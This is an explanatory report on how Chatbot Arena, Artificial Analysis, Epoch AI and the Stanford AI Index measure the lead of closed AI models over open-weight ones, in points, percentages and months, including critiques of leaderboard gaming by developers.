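# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones, as measured by Chatbot Arena, Artificial Analysis and the Stanford AI Index

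## Open weights, closed models and the units of a gap

A large language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights, which training produces. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computers, study it and train it further. Developers of open-weight models post the file for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek has done with its own. Developers of closed models, also called proprietary models, keep the file private and offer access through an app or a programming interface (an API), as OpenAI does with GPT-5 and Anthropic does with Claude.

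The best closed models have usually been ahead of open ones, and several organisations measure the gap. Their results for the same months can be hard to reconcile. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the gap at 1.7% in February 2025 and described it as almost gone. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, records its widest gap, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024. The two figures use different units and come from different tests, so they may not contradict each other.

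### What counts as open

AI models differ in how much access outsiders have to them. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives Google's medical model Med-Gemini as an example of a model that only its developers can use. Outsiders could use GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 through an API, and they could download Llama 3.3. The comparison excludes models like Med-Gemini because nobody except their developers can test them. "Closed" therefore means a model that outsiders can use, but only through its developer's service or hosts that the developer has licensed.

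"Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open source". An open source software licence lets people use, study, change and share a program along with its source code. The nearest thing to source code for an AI model is its training code and training data, and developers often withhold one or both. Many downloadable models also carry licence terms that do not meet the full definition of open source, which is why Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* uses the term "open weights". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. When Artificial Analysis (2025) began scoring models for openness, no model it assessed received full marks.

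A model's licence doesn't affect its test scores, so the trackers can treat all downloadable models alike. The research group Epoch AI, which maintains its own index of model capability, records whether a licence is unrestricted or limits use, and one of its earlier tables also has a non-commercial class. This report counts models in all of these classes as open-weight.

The terms "open-weight" and "closed" describe individual models, and the same company can release both kinds. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but released Qwen3-Max only through an API.

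The "frontier" is the best score that any publicly available model had reached by a given date. It rises only when a better model comes out, and it never falls. Each test has its own frontier, and a model that leads on one may rank much lower on another. Some analysts count only closed models, which gives the same frontier as long as a closed model holds the record.

### The trackers

Arena is a public website that opened in 2023 as LMSYS Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a statistical model turns these votes into a rating for each AI model, much like a chess rating. The ratings measure which answers people prefer, so they don't require an answer key.

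Artificial Analysis is a benchmarking firm that runs tests itself, under the same conditions for every model. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests across four equally weighted areas: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Because the tests change from version to version, the firm also publishes a Progress Index, which it describes as a single scale for models released years apart.

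Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page describes the yearly report as tracking, collating and presenting data. The 2025 edition took its test scores from leaderboards, public repositories, company papers and blog posts, and assumed that companies had reported their own scores accurately. Its headline comparison of open and closed models uses Arena ratings. Agreement between the AI Index and Arena about that gap is therefore not independent confirmation, since both use the same votes.

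### Points, percent and months

The simplest way to measure how much better the best closed model is today is to subtract the best open-weight model's rating from its rating, which gives a gap in points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March 2026 the top closed model on Arena, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503 and the top open-weight model, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1,454, a gap of 49 points.

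Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported a gap of 6 points on the Intelligence Index in April 2026, and Epoch AI reported an average gap of 8 points on its own index between January and May of that year. Points on one index are not equivalent to points on another, so readers cannot tell from these figures which gap is larger. Epoch AI warns that its scale is arbitrary and that only differences between models are meaningful. It compares the 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 to give readers a sense of the gap's size.

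Expressing an Arena lead as a percentage of the score doesn't make sense, because Arena ratings have no meaningful zero, such as no correct answers on a test. The 2026 AI Index gives the same 49-point gap as 3.4% in one place and 3.3% in another. Dividing by the open model's 1,454 yields the higher figure, and dividing by the closed model's 1,503 yields the lower. That discrepancy is small, but the percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the models and votes would be unchanged and the gap would still be 49 points, but the percentage would drop to 2.0%.

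Stanford HAI reported that closed models' lead over open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, shrank from 15.9 percentage points in late 2023 to 0.1 at the end of 2024. Each figure is the difference between two shares of correct answers, so the scale is fixed and meaningful.

A gap in months measures how long ago closed models were at the level open ones have reached now. The large advantage of this unit is that it doesn't depend on how scores are scaled, since stretching the ratings or moving the zero changes neither the order of the models nor their release dates. Lags on Arena and on a coding test are therefore at least in the same unit, although each still reflects what its own test measures.

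A gap measured in months does not show how many points separate open and closed models, because the number of points gained per month varies with how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found an average gap of 7 points and 3 months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, and a gap of 8 points and 4 months for early 2026. If neither closed nor open developers released anything for six months, the gap in points would stay the same, but the lag would grow by six months.

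### The look-back rule

Most lags in months come from one procedure, which works as follows.

1. Take an open-weight model, its score on some scale, and the date D on which its weights became public.
2. Line up the closed models on the same scale in order of public release.
3. Find the first one whose score equals or exceeds the open model's, and call its release date T.
4. The lag is D − T.

Stanford HAI dates the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering, to 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025. If o1-preview was the first closed model at R1's level, the lag is the time between those dates, which is 130 days, or 4.3 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also found a 130-day lag for R1 using the Progress Index.

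The rule is easy to apply, but a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months, because the best closed score rises in steps as new models are released. Suppose R1 had scored slightly higher than o1-preview, and no other closed model had matched R1 before OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024. The search would then pass over o1-preview and stop at o1, and the lag would fall from 130 days to 46.

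Test scores contain some statistical noise, so the measured gap depends partly on how an analyst treats near-ties. Epoch AI treats them leniently. It resamples its test results many times and recomputes the whole index each time. If the open model comes out ahead of an older frontier model in at least 5% of these recomputations, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. This rule gives the average gap of four months for early 2026. If Epoch had required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the same models and tests would have given an average of six months.

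The lag also depends on the date to which it is counted. Lag at release is the look-back figure on the day an open model's weights became public. Lag on a later date is the figure for the best open-weight model available on that date, counted up to that date, so it includes any time since the model's release. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. Epoch's averages are of the later-date kind, because Epoch calculates a figure for every day of its period, including days on which open developers released nothing. Such an average will tend to exceed the lags measured on release days, and the two do not belong in one series.

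### Looking back and looking ahead

A lag of 130 days can be read in two ways. In January 2025, it was the age of the closed model that the best open one had just matched, which is the backward-looking gap. It was also the time that an open-weight model would take, counting from September 2024, to match o1-preview. This is the forward-looking gap, and it is more interesting for most purposes. For example, a company deciding whether to wait for a downloadable model wants to know when today's best closed model will have an open equal.

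Nobody could have known the forward-looking gap for o1-preview when it was released in September 2024, because no open model had matched it yet. Sixty days later, an observer could say only that the gap was at least sixty days. The same is true of whichever closed model leads now. The backward-looking gap can be measured on any day, because it depends only on dates that have already passed.

Plotting each completed gap at the date of the closed model that opened it would make the gap seem to be shrinking at the recent end of the chart, whether or not it was. Among recent closed models, only those that open models matched quickly have a completed gap. The slower cases are missing because open models have not yet matched them. Plotting each gap at the date of the open model that closed it avoids this problem.

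Forecasts from past gaps also assume that open developers will keep catching up at some known pace. In *Prediction*, a post on Doubleword's blog, Dborin predicted that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best open-weight model was the Kimi model with the 93-day lag.

### Choices that come before the arithmetic

Developers sometimes announce that they will publish a model's weights but offer only an API in the meantime, so a comparison needs a rule for when the model counts as open. Mozilla puts such models in a separate category, "weights promised, not shipped", while Raschka counts a model from the day its weights are public. Under the definitions used here, a model with promised weights is closed until people can download them.

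The same question comes up for closed models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, but at first only selected researchers and developers could use it. Epoch AI dates the released version to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Any open-weight model that matched o3 would look almost four months further behind if the gap were counted from the announcement. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the leaderboard admits models with downloadable weights, a public API or a public app, and it allows early entries if the developer commits to a public release within two weeks of the score.

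The published lags compare only publicly released models, so they give little indication of how far apart the laboratories themselves are. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Epoch AI says the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety or commercial reasons, and lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too low. Arena does collect votes on some unreleased models, under code names, but it gives those results to the developer privately.

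The remaining choice is which reasoning-effort setting to use. Many current models have a setting for how much computation they spend before answering, so one model can have several scores. In Epoch AI's 2025 table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 with extended reasoning off and 142.4 with a large reasoning allowance, a difference of more than half the average open–closed gap at the time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts show each model at its highest-scoring setting. A tracker that ran open models at full effort and closed ones at a lower default would show a shorter lag even if no open model had improved.

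## Human votes: Chatbot Arena and the Stanford AI Index

Stanford's 1.7% figure comes entirely from Chatbot Arena's ratings, so its meaning depends on who votes, what they ask, and how Arena turns their votes into ratings.

### From votes to ratings

Arena started as a research project at UC Berkeley. The research group LMSYS launched the site in May 2023 with a post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes. All nine were open, so the leaderboard could not show a gap between open and closed models until LMSYS added GPT-4, Claude and other closed models soon afterwards. By 22 November 2026, Arena had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

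*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four buttons a visitor can use to vote: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on the method, describes a filter that also removes conversations that name a model or its maker.

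The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. It gives each AI model one number for its strength and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers. It then finds the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The method can rank two models that were never compared directly by using their results against common opponents.

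On Arena's scale, which borrows its units from chess, a model with a lead of d points should win this share of votes against the other:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's December update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explains that it switched to Bradley–Terry because chess players improve and decline, while most AI models stay the same. That assumption is safer for open-weight models, since a downloaded file doesn't change, whereas a company can alter a model behind an API without telling anyone. LMSYS rated two versions of GPT-4 separately, and the older scored 1,201 and the newer 1,152. It could not tell whether voters preferred the older version or whether the voters and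 opponents had changed between the two.

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 past battles again, looking up facts where needed. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters missing factual errors. Voters preferred the closed GPT-4-Turbo to the open Llama-2-13B in 81% of cases, while the two students did so in 87% and 89%. On Arena's scale, the voters' preferences give GPT-4-Turbo a lead of about 250 points, and the students' preferences give it a lead of 330 to 370. The sample is small, but it suggests that casual votes make a stronger model's lead look smaller than careful checking would. The effect is probably not specific to open models, because the students' judgments also widened GPT-4-Turbo's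 lead over another closed model.

The measured gap also depends on the mix of questions. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, this time with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. An overall Arena rating averages over whatever visitors ask, and Chiang and colleagues expected those visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

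### The gap that nearly disappeared

According to Stanford HAI's 2025 report, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 8.04% in early January 2024 and by 1.70% in February 2025. The February scores were 1,385 for a Google model and 1,362 for a DeepSeek model. OpenAI's best model scored 1,366.

The percentage depends on where the scale starts. Arena adds 1,000 to every rating only to match the range of chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". Without the 1,000, the same 23-point lead would be 6.4% of the open model's score, but the closed model's predicted share of the votes would still be about 53%.

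For the same reason, such percentages can't be compared across dates or boards. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its scoring code, includes ratings computed from a sample of votes published in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads those ratings with 1,124, and the best open-weight model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, has 1,074. That 50-point lead is 4.6% of the open model's score. The 49-point lead that Stanford reported for March 2026 is 3.4%, because the scores there are higher. In both cases, voters would prefer the closed model about 57% of the time.

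The 8.04% gap from January 2024 is harder to convert because the result depends on which score Stanford divided by. LMSYS's table from the previous month had the best open model at 1,105. If the open score was between 1,100 and 1,200, the closed leader was ahead by about 90 points, which corresponds to winning 63% of votes. On this estimate, its win rate fell from about 63% to 53%, so the gap shrank a great deal.

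Stanford's other evidence came from tests with fixed answers. On MMLU, the closed models' lead had shrunk to 0.1 points by the end of 2024, and Stanford credits Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 with much of the change. Stanford also charted a narrowing gap between open and closed models on HumanEval (short programming tasks), MATH (competition mathematics) and MMMU (university-level questions that include images), but its discussion of that gap gave a figure only for MMLU. Its figures for the other three tests compare American and Chinese models. Over 2024 those gaps fell from 31.6 points to 3.7 on HumanEval, from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH and from 13.5 to 8.1 on MMMU. These figures overlap with the open–closed comparison because DeepSeek's models are both Chinese and open-weight, but they don't measure the gap between open and closed models.

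The best models were already near the maximum score on several of these tests. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) lists MMLU and HumanEval among the saturated tests. The best MMLU score was 92.3%, above the human baseline of 89.8%, and OpenAI's o1 had reached 94.8% on MATH. On MMMU, where the American lead over China shrank least, o1 scored 78.2%, still below the human baseline of 82.6%. When the leading models are near the maximum score, other models can catch up on the test without catching up in general.

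The 0.1-point gap on MMLU is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Stanford notes that developers' MMLU results can differ by as much as five points from those that academic researchers later obtain. Saturation may not be the only reason for the small gap, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. That was the best score of the fifteen models Stanford charted, although o1 was not among them. Artificial Analysis's test suite showed open and closed models less evenly matched that winter.

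### Style control and the 2026 revision

A year later, Stanford HAI instead reported that the gap had briefly closed in 2024 and then reopened in 2025. The new edition also used a different Arena score, which corrects for how answers look.

Voters tend to like long, well-formatted answers. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes a correction called style control. It extends the usual calculation to include how the two answers in each battle differ in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The calculation then estimates how many votes each of these features attracts by itself and excludes that effect from the model's rating. It divides the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens (pieces of words) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers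 of 500 and 520.

Length had by far the largest effect. With style control, the closed models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while the open-weight Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, along with the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus. On a subset of hard prompts, Llama rose to third place. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an answer is sometimes longer because it is better, for example when it explains its reasoning. In such cases, style control underrates the model.

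The table below sets the published gaps beside the share of votes that the closed model should win.

| Date | Closed lead in points | Lead as published | Closed model's expected share of votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition |
| December 2023 | 112 | points only | 66% | LMSYS |
| January 2024 | about 90 | 8.04% | about 63% | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition |
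| August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition |
| February 2025 | 23 | 1.70% | 53% | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition |
| February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition |
| March 2026 | 49 | 3.3% (of closed score) or 3.4% (of open score) | 57% | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition |

The 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index give different gaps for February 2025. In the 2025 edition, the best open-weight model is 23 points behind a Google model, while in the 2026 edition, DeepSeek-R1 is 5 points behind OpenAI's o1. Stanford labelled the 2026 edition's scores "Style Control On" but put no such label on the Arena charts in the 2025 edition, which mentions style control only for a separate automated test. The 2025 edition therefore probably used scores without style control, which would explain why both the gap and the leading closed model changed. The two editions may also have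 used scores from different days in February, which could account for part of the difference.

Stanford's numbers don't quite fit its account of a gap that closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. The 5-point gap in February 2025 is smaller than the 7-point gap in August 2024, when Llama-3.1-405B was the best open-weight model. One of the closed models that Stanford says reopened the gap, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. The figures better fit a gap that widened in autumn 2024, almost closed again with DeepSeek-R1, and then widened for longer from March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

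The smallest of these gaps may be noise. In LMArena's July 2025 sample, the 95% confidence interval for the updated DeepSeek-R1 runs from 1,067 to 1,082, about 7 points either side of its rating. The full leaderboard is less noisy because it has more votes, but a lead of 5 or 7 points is still close to a tie.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The 2026 AI Index also warns that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the same argument in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They used records of about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and a sample of live battles they collected from January to March 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which releases open-weight models and had asked Arena why one of these seemed to appear so rarely.

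One of their complaints is that a developer can privately test several unreleased variants and publish only the best. Every rating contains some luck, so the best of several will on average be too high. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Arena (2025) itself counted more than 300 pre-release evaluations by April of that year.

The size of the advantage is much less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. If the variants' ratings follow a bell curve, the best of 10 will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 will average 1.87, so the two results would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Arena replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that this choice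 determines the answer, which seems right. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects even that to vanish as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real site. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, as Arena pointed out. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with margins that overlap only slightly.

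New votes will correct a rating that was inflated by chance, but they won't remove a real difference in how much voters like two variants. Arena thinks it is good that developers can find and release the one voters prefer. That is reasonable for a site that measures preference, but it is a problem when people treat the ratings as a measure of general ability.

Private testing can make the open–closed gap look larger or smaller. Google's privately tested variants were nearly all closed Gemini models, and a Google model held first place in the 2025 AI Index's February figures. Selecting among these variants may have added a few points to its 23-point lead. Meta tested its variants before releasing Llama 4, an open-weight model, so selecting among them would have made the gap look smaller. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the model one developer published after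 27 private tests appeared in second place.

Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Arena's explanation that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to voters. Arena then added the downloadable version. Counting the customised entry as open-weight would have made the gap look too small, but the February figures are not affected because they predate both entries.

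Unequal access to data more clearly favors closed models. Singh and colleagues estimate that closed models received 61.4% of the data from battles, 83 open-weight models 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena disputed the last figure and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The two sides mostly differ over categories, since the paper's two open groups together received 38.6%. Singh and colleagues also found that on some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of battles. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Developers who connect their own API also see every prompt sent to their models, while those whose models run on another company's servers can request only 20% of the data.

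To test whether such data helps, the authors trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, as judged by GPT-4o. Their MMLU scores didn't improve. Arena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not Arena, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain with real voters. But the results make it plausible that a developer with more Arena data could raise its rating without making its model better at much else. If closed developers have used their larger share in this way, Arena overstates their general lead.

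The paper's last criticism concerns retired models. Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones, so their ratings rest on old prompts. Prompts change over time. The share in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to little more than half in January 2025. This hardly affects the gap between today's two leaders, because both still receive votes. It is more likely to distort a lag measured in months, because the look-back rule compares a new open-weight model with older closed ones, many of which no longer receive votes.

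Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that its policy had been public since 1 March 2024. LMSYS must have revised the policy page after that date, so the page may not match what was first published. It cites over 800,000 votes (LMSYS, 2024), more than three times the total in January 2024, when the site was collecting one or two thousand a day.

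Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. In an earlier reply, Arena had stressed that it publishes scores only for released models. That reply disappointed Willison, who thought it avoided the main objection, which was that developers can test dozens of variants and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

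### Arena in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall text board with 1,527 points. Two more Gemini 4 models followed with 1,520 and 1,512, and Meta's Muse Wonder also had 1,512. Claude models filled the rest of the top ten, down to 1,501. All ten belong to closed model families, so the best open-weight model was at least 26 points behind the leader, a gap at which Gemini would win 54% of votes between the two. In an earlier price comparison from Arena, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash had 1,475 points. If that rating still held in November, the gap was at most 52 points, or 57% of votes. In that case, it had grown little, if at all, since March, and may have halved.

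In *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, the investor Tunguz (2026) concluded in July that open-weight models had repeatedly caught up on Arena since 2023 but had "not materially led". That month Moonshot's Kimi K3 did lead Arena's frontend coding board, a narrower ranking for building websites. The later Kimi K3.1 Pro joined the WebDev coding board on 23 October, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Moonshot published its weights twelve days later, so until then it counted as a closed model.

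## Composite test scores: Artificial Analysis and its disagreement with the votes

Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index by scoring models on a fixed set of tasks rather than by collecting votes. One calculation from these scores puts the best open-weight model almost ten months behind the leading closed models in the winter of 2024–25, when Arena's voters could hardly tell the leading open and closed models apart.

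### Building the Intelligence Index

Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 16 June 2026, had nine tests. Half of the weight went to three tests of agents, meaning models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. GDPval-AA (20%) sets professional tasks that end in a document or other file, Terminal-Bench (16%) has the model operate a computer by typed commands, and τ³-Bench (14%) is set in banking. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, had 12%. AA-Omniscience supplied two scores, one for knowing facts (8%) and one for not making them up (4%). SciCode, on scientific programming, had 8%. GPQA, on science questions, AA-LCR, on long documents, and CritPt, on research-level physics, had 6% each.

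The gap between two models on the index is a weighted sum of their gaps on the tests:

gap = sum over all tests of (weight × difference in score)

In April 2026, the three best open-weight models scored 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.5 scored 44%. The test counts for 12% of the composite score, so that difference adds about one point to the gap. If Artificial Analysis gives more weight to a test on which open models do badly, the gap grows even if the models stay the same.

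Marking a business report takes judgment, so Artificial Analysis uses AI judges for AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that joined the index in September 2026. The judges compare pairs of submissions, and Artificial Analysis computes ratings from the results, much as Arena does with votes. To convert a rating into a test score, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 earns half marks. At the test's current weight of 15%, a lead of 100 rating points is worth 0.75 points on the index. A different conversion would give a different gap between models from the same submissions.

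Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit favouritism towards a judge's own family of models. All three are closed, so any remaining favouritism would tend to widen the measured gap between open and closed models.

Artificial Analysis replaces tests when the best models score too close together to be ranked, or when developers could train on the questions. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that the leading models had largely mastered all three. Version 4.1 dropped IFBench for the same reason, and version 4.2 dropped GPQA in September. With version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) also raised the weight of tests with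 withheld questions or answers from 20% to 40%, to make the index harder to game. It had postponed changes to keep the index stable during a run of major launches, but decided that the leading models were advancing too fast to wait for version 5.

### The gap through version 4

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 led the index with 51 points, and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, had 42. At the end of April, GPT-5.5 had 60 and Kimi K2.6 had 54. In mid-July, Claude Fable 5 had 60 and Kimi K3 had 57. The gap was 9 points, then 6, then 3, but it didn't narrow steadily between those dates.

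Kimi K2.6 was only 3 points behind the leaders when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it on 20 April, but the gap doubled three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The July figure relies on Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported only that Moonshot planned to release them. Until it did, the best downloadable model's score was at least 51, which GLM-5.2 had reached in June, so the gap was at most 9 points.

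Even so, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) placed Kimi K3 third overall, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* called it the closest open models had come to the state of the art since Llama 3 in 2024. On this index, though, Kimi K2.6 had briefly come just as close in April.

The tests also changed between April and July, so the two gaps are not on the same scale. Five leading models have published scores on both versions:

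| Model | Access | Version 4.0, 30 April | Version 4.1, 16 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Open-weight | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 52 | 44 | −8 |

The new version widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 from 6 points to 12, because it rewarded models that were good at long agent tasks and GPT-5.5 was much better at these than the other four. It didn't simply penalise open models, since the closed Gemini model fell as far as Kimi and the gap between them stayed at 3. DeepSeek V4 Pro also moved from third to first among the three open models, so a look-back calculation could give a different lag.

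Version 4.3 lowered the scores again. Claude Fable 5 went from 60 to 50 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 59 to 47. When Artificial Analysis announced this version, two closed models tied for the lead at 53, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were the best open-weight models. By late October the gap on version 4.3 was 3 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). That figure apparently counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, though its weights were a week from release. On version 5 the gap was 12 points.

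By Artificial Analysis's figures, the gap shrank from 13 points to 6 in the year to April 2026, but it may have started wider. Artificial Analysis put the best open-weight model of a year earlier at 22 and the best closed one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 35. Both scores are on version 4.0 of its index, so the scale is consistent. But OpenAI had released o3 two weeks before the end of April 2025. If o3 scored above 35, as its much higher rating on Epoch AI's index suggests, the earlier gap was wider than 13 points.

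### One scale for models released years apart

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index on 27 October 2026. The index uses item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, began as a way to compare students who had taken exams of different difficulty. The method estimates how capable each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. In its simplest form, it assumes:

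expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Arena uses the same curve to relate the gap between two models to their win rates, with an opposing model in place of the test.

Suppose that three models have taken two tests, and that the easy test has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
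|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| B | 95% | 73% | 3 |
| C | not taken | 50% | 2 |

Model A's 73% on the easy test implies a capability of about 1, and Model B's 95% implies about 3. B scored 73% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must be about 2. Model C scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also about 2. C is therefore more capable than A, although its score is lower. A and C took different tests, so they can be compared only because B took both.

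Fitting real test scores requires a slightly more flexible curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the model behind Epoch AI's index, assumes that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability, except near the ends of a test's range. Near the top, a small difference in score reflects a large difference in capability. On the simple curve above, going from 98% to 99% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 67%. This keeps two models from looking equal just because both score near 100%, but it also magnifies noise and errors in the answer key.

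A model's score under item response theory can change as new results come in. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2 at 134.8 in its 2025 table and 140.6 in its 2026 table, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.0. That revision of almost 6 points is nearly as large as the average gap between open and closed models. A single number also hides differences between skills, so a model excellent at coding and poor at recalling facts may get the same score as one that is average at both.

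### Lags on the Progress Index and on Epoch's index

The Progress Index is the better of Artificial Analysis's two scales for measuring lags, which is why Raschka used it. On the day its weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, counting from the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind, but its release didn't change the overall lag because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored higher. The other four figures show no clear trend over two and a half years.

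Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. By 3 December no downloadable model had matched a newer closed model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag falls only when a stronger open model matches a more recent closed one, and it falls by the number of days between the two closed models' releases. On 3 December the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points and Kimi had 337.

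Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, gives similar average lags of three months up to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Epoch AI calls the later gap slightly larger, but the method note to its 2025 analysis puts the earlier average at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which easily includes four. Epoch also changed its method, averaging the lag over levels of capability in 2025 and over days in 2026. The two results are therefore weak evidence that the gap has grown. The lag also varied widely around these averages. Open developers took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

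### The winter of 2024–25

Based on Arena's votes, the best closed model was only 1.7% ahead of the best open-weight one in February 2025. Yet *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds its widest gap, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024. The paper scores models of all dates on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, and on that index Claude 3 Opus had reached V3's level in March 2024.

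Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different open models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, between V3's release and Stanford's February reading. R1's lag on the Progress Index is 4.3 months, which is 5.5 months shorter than V3's, but V3's lag was measured on a different scale, so the difference can't all be attributed to R1.

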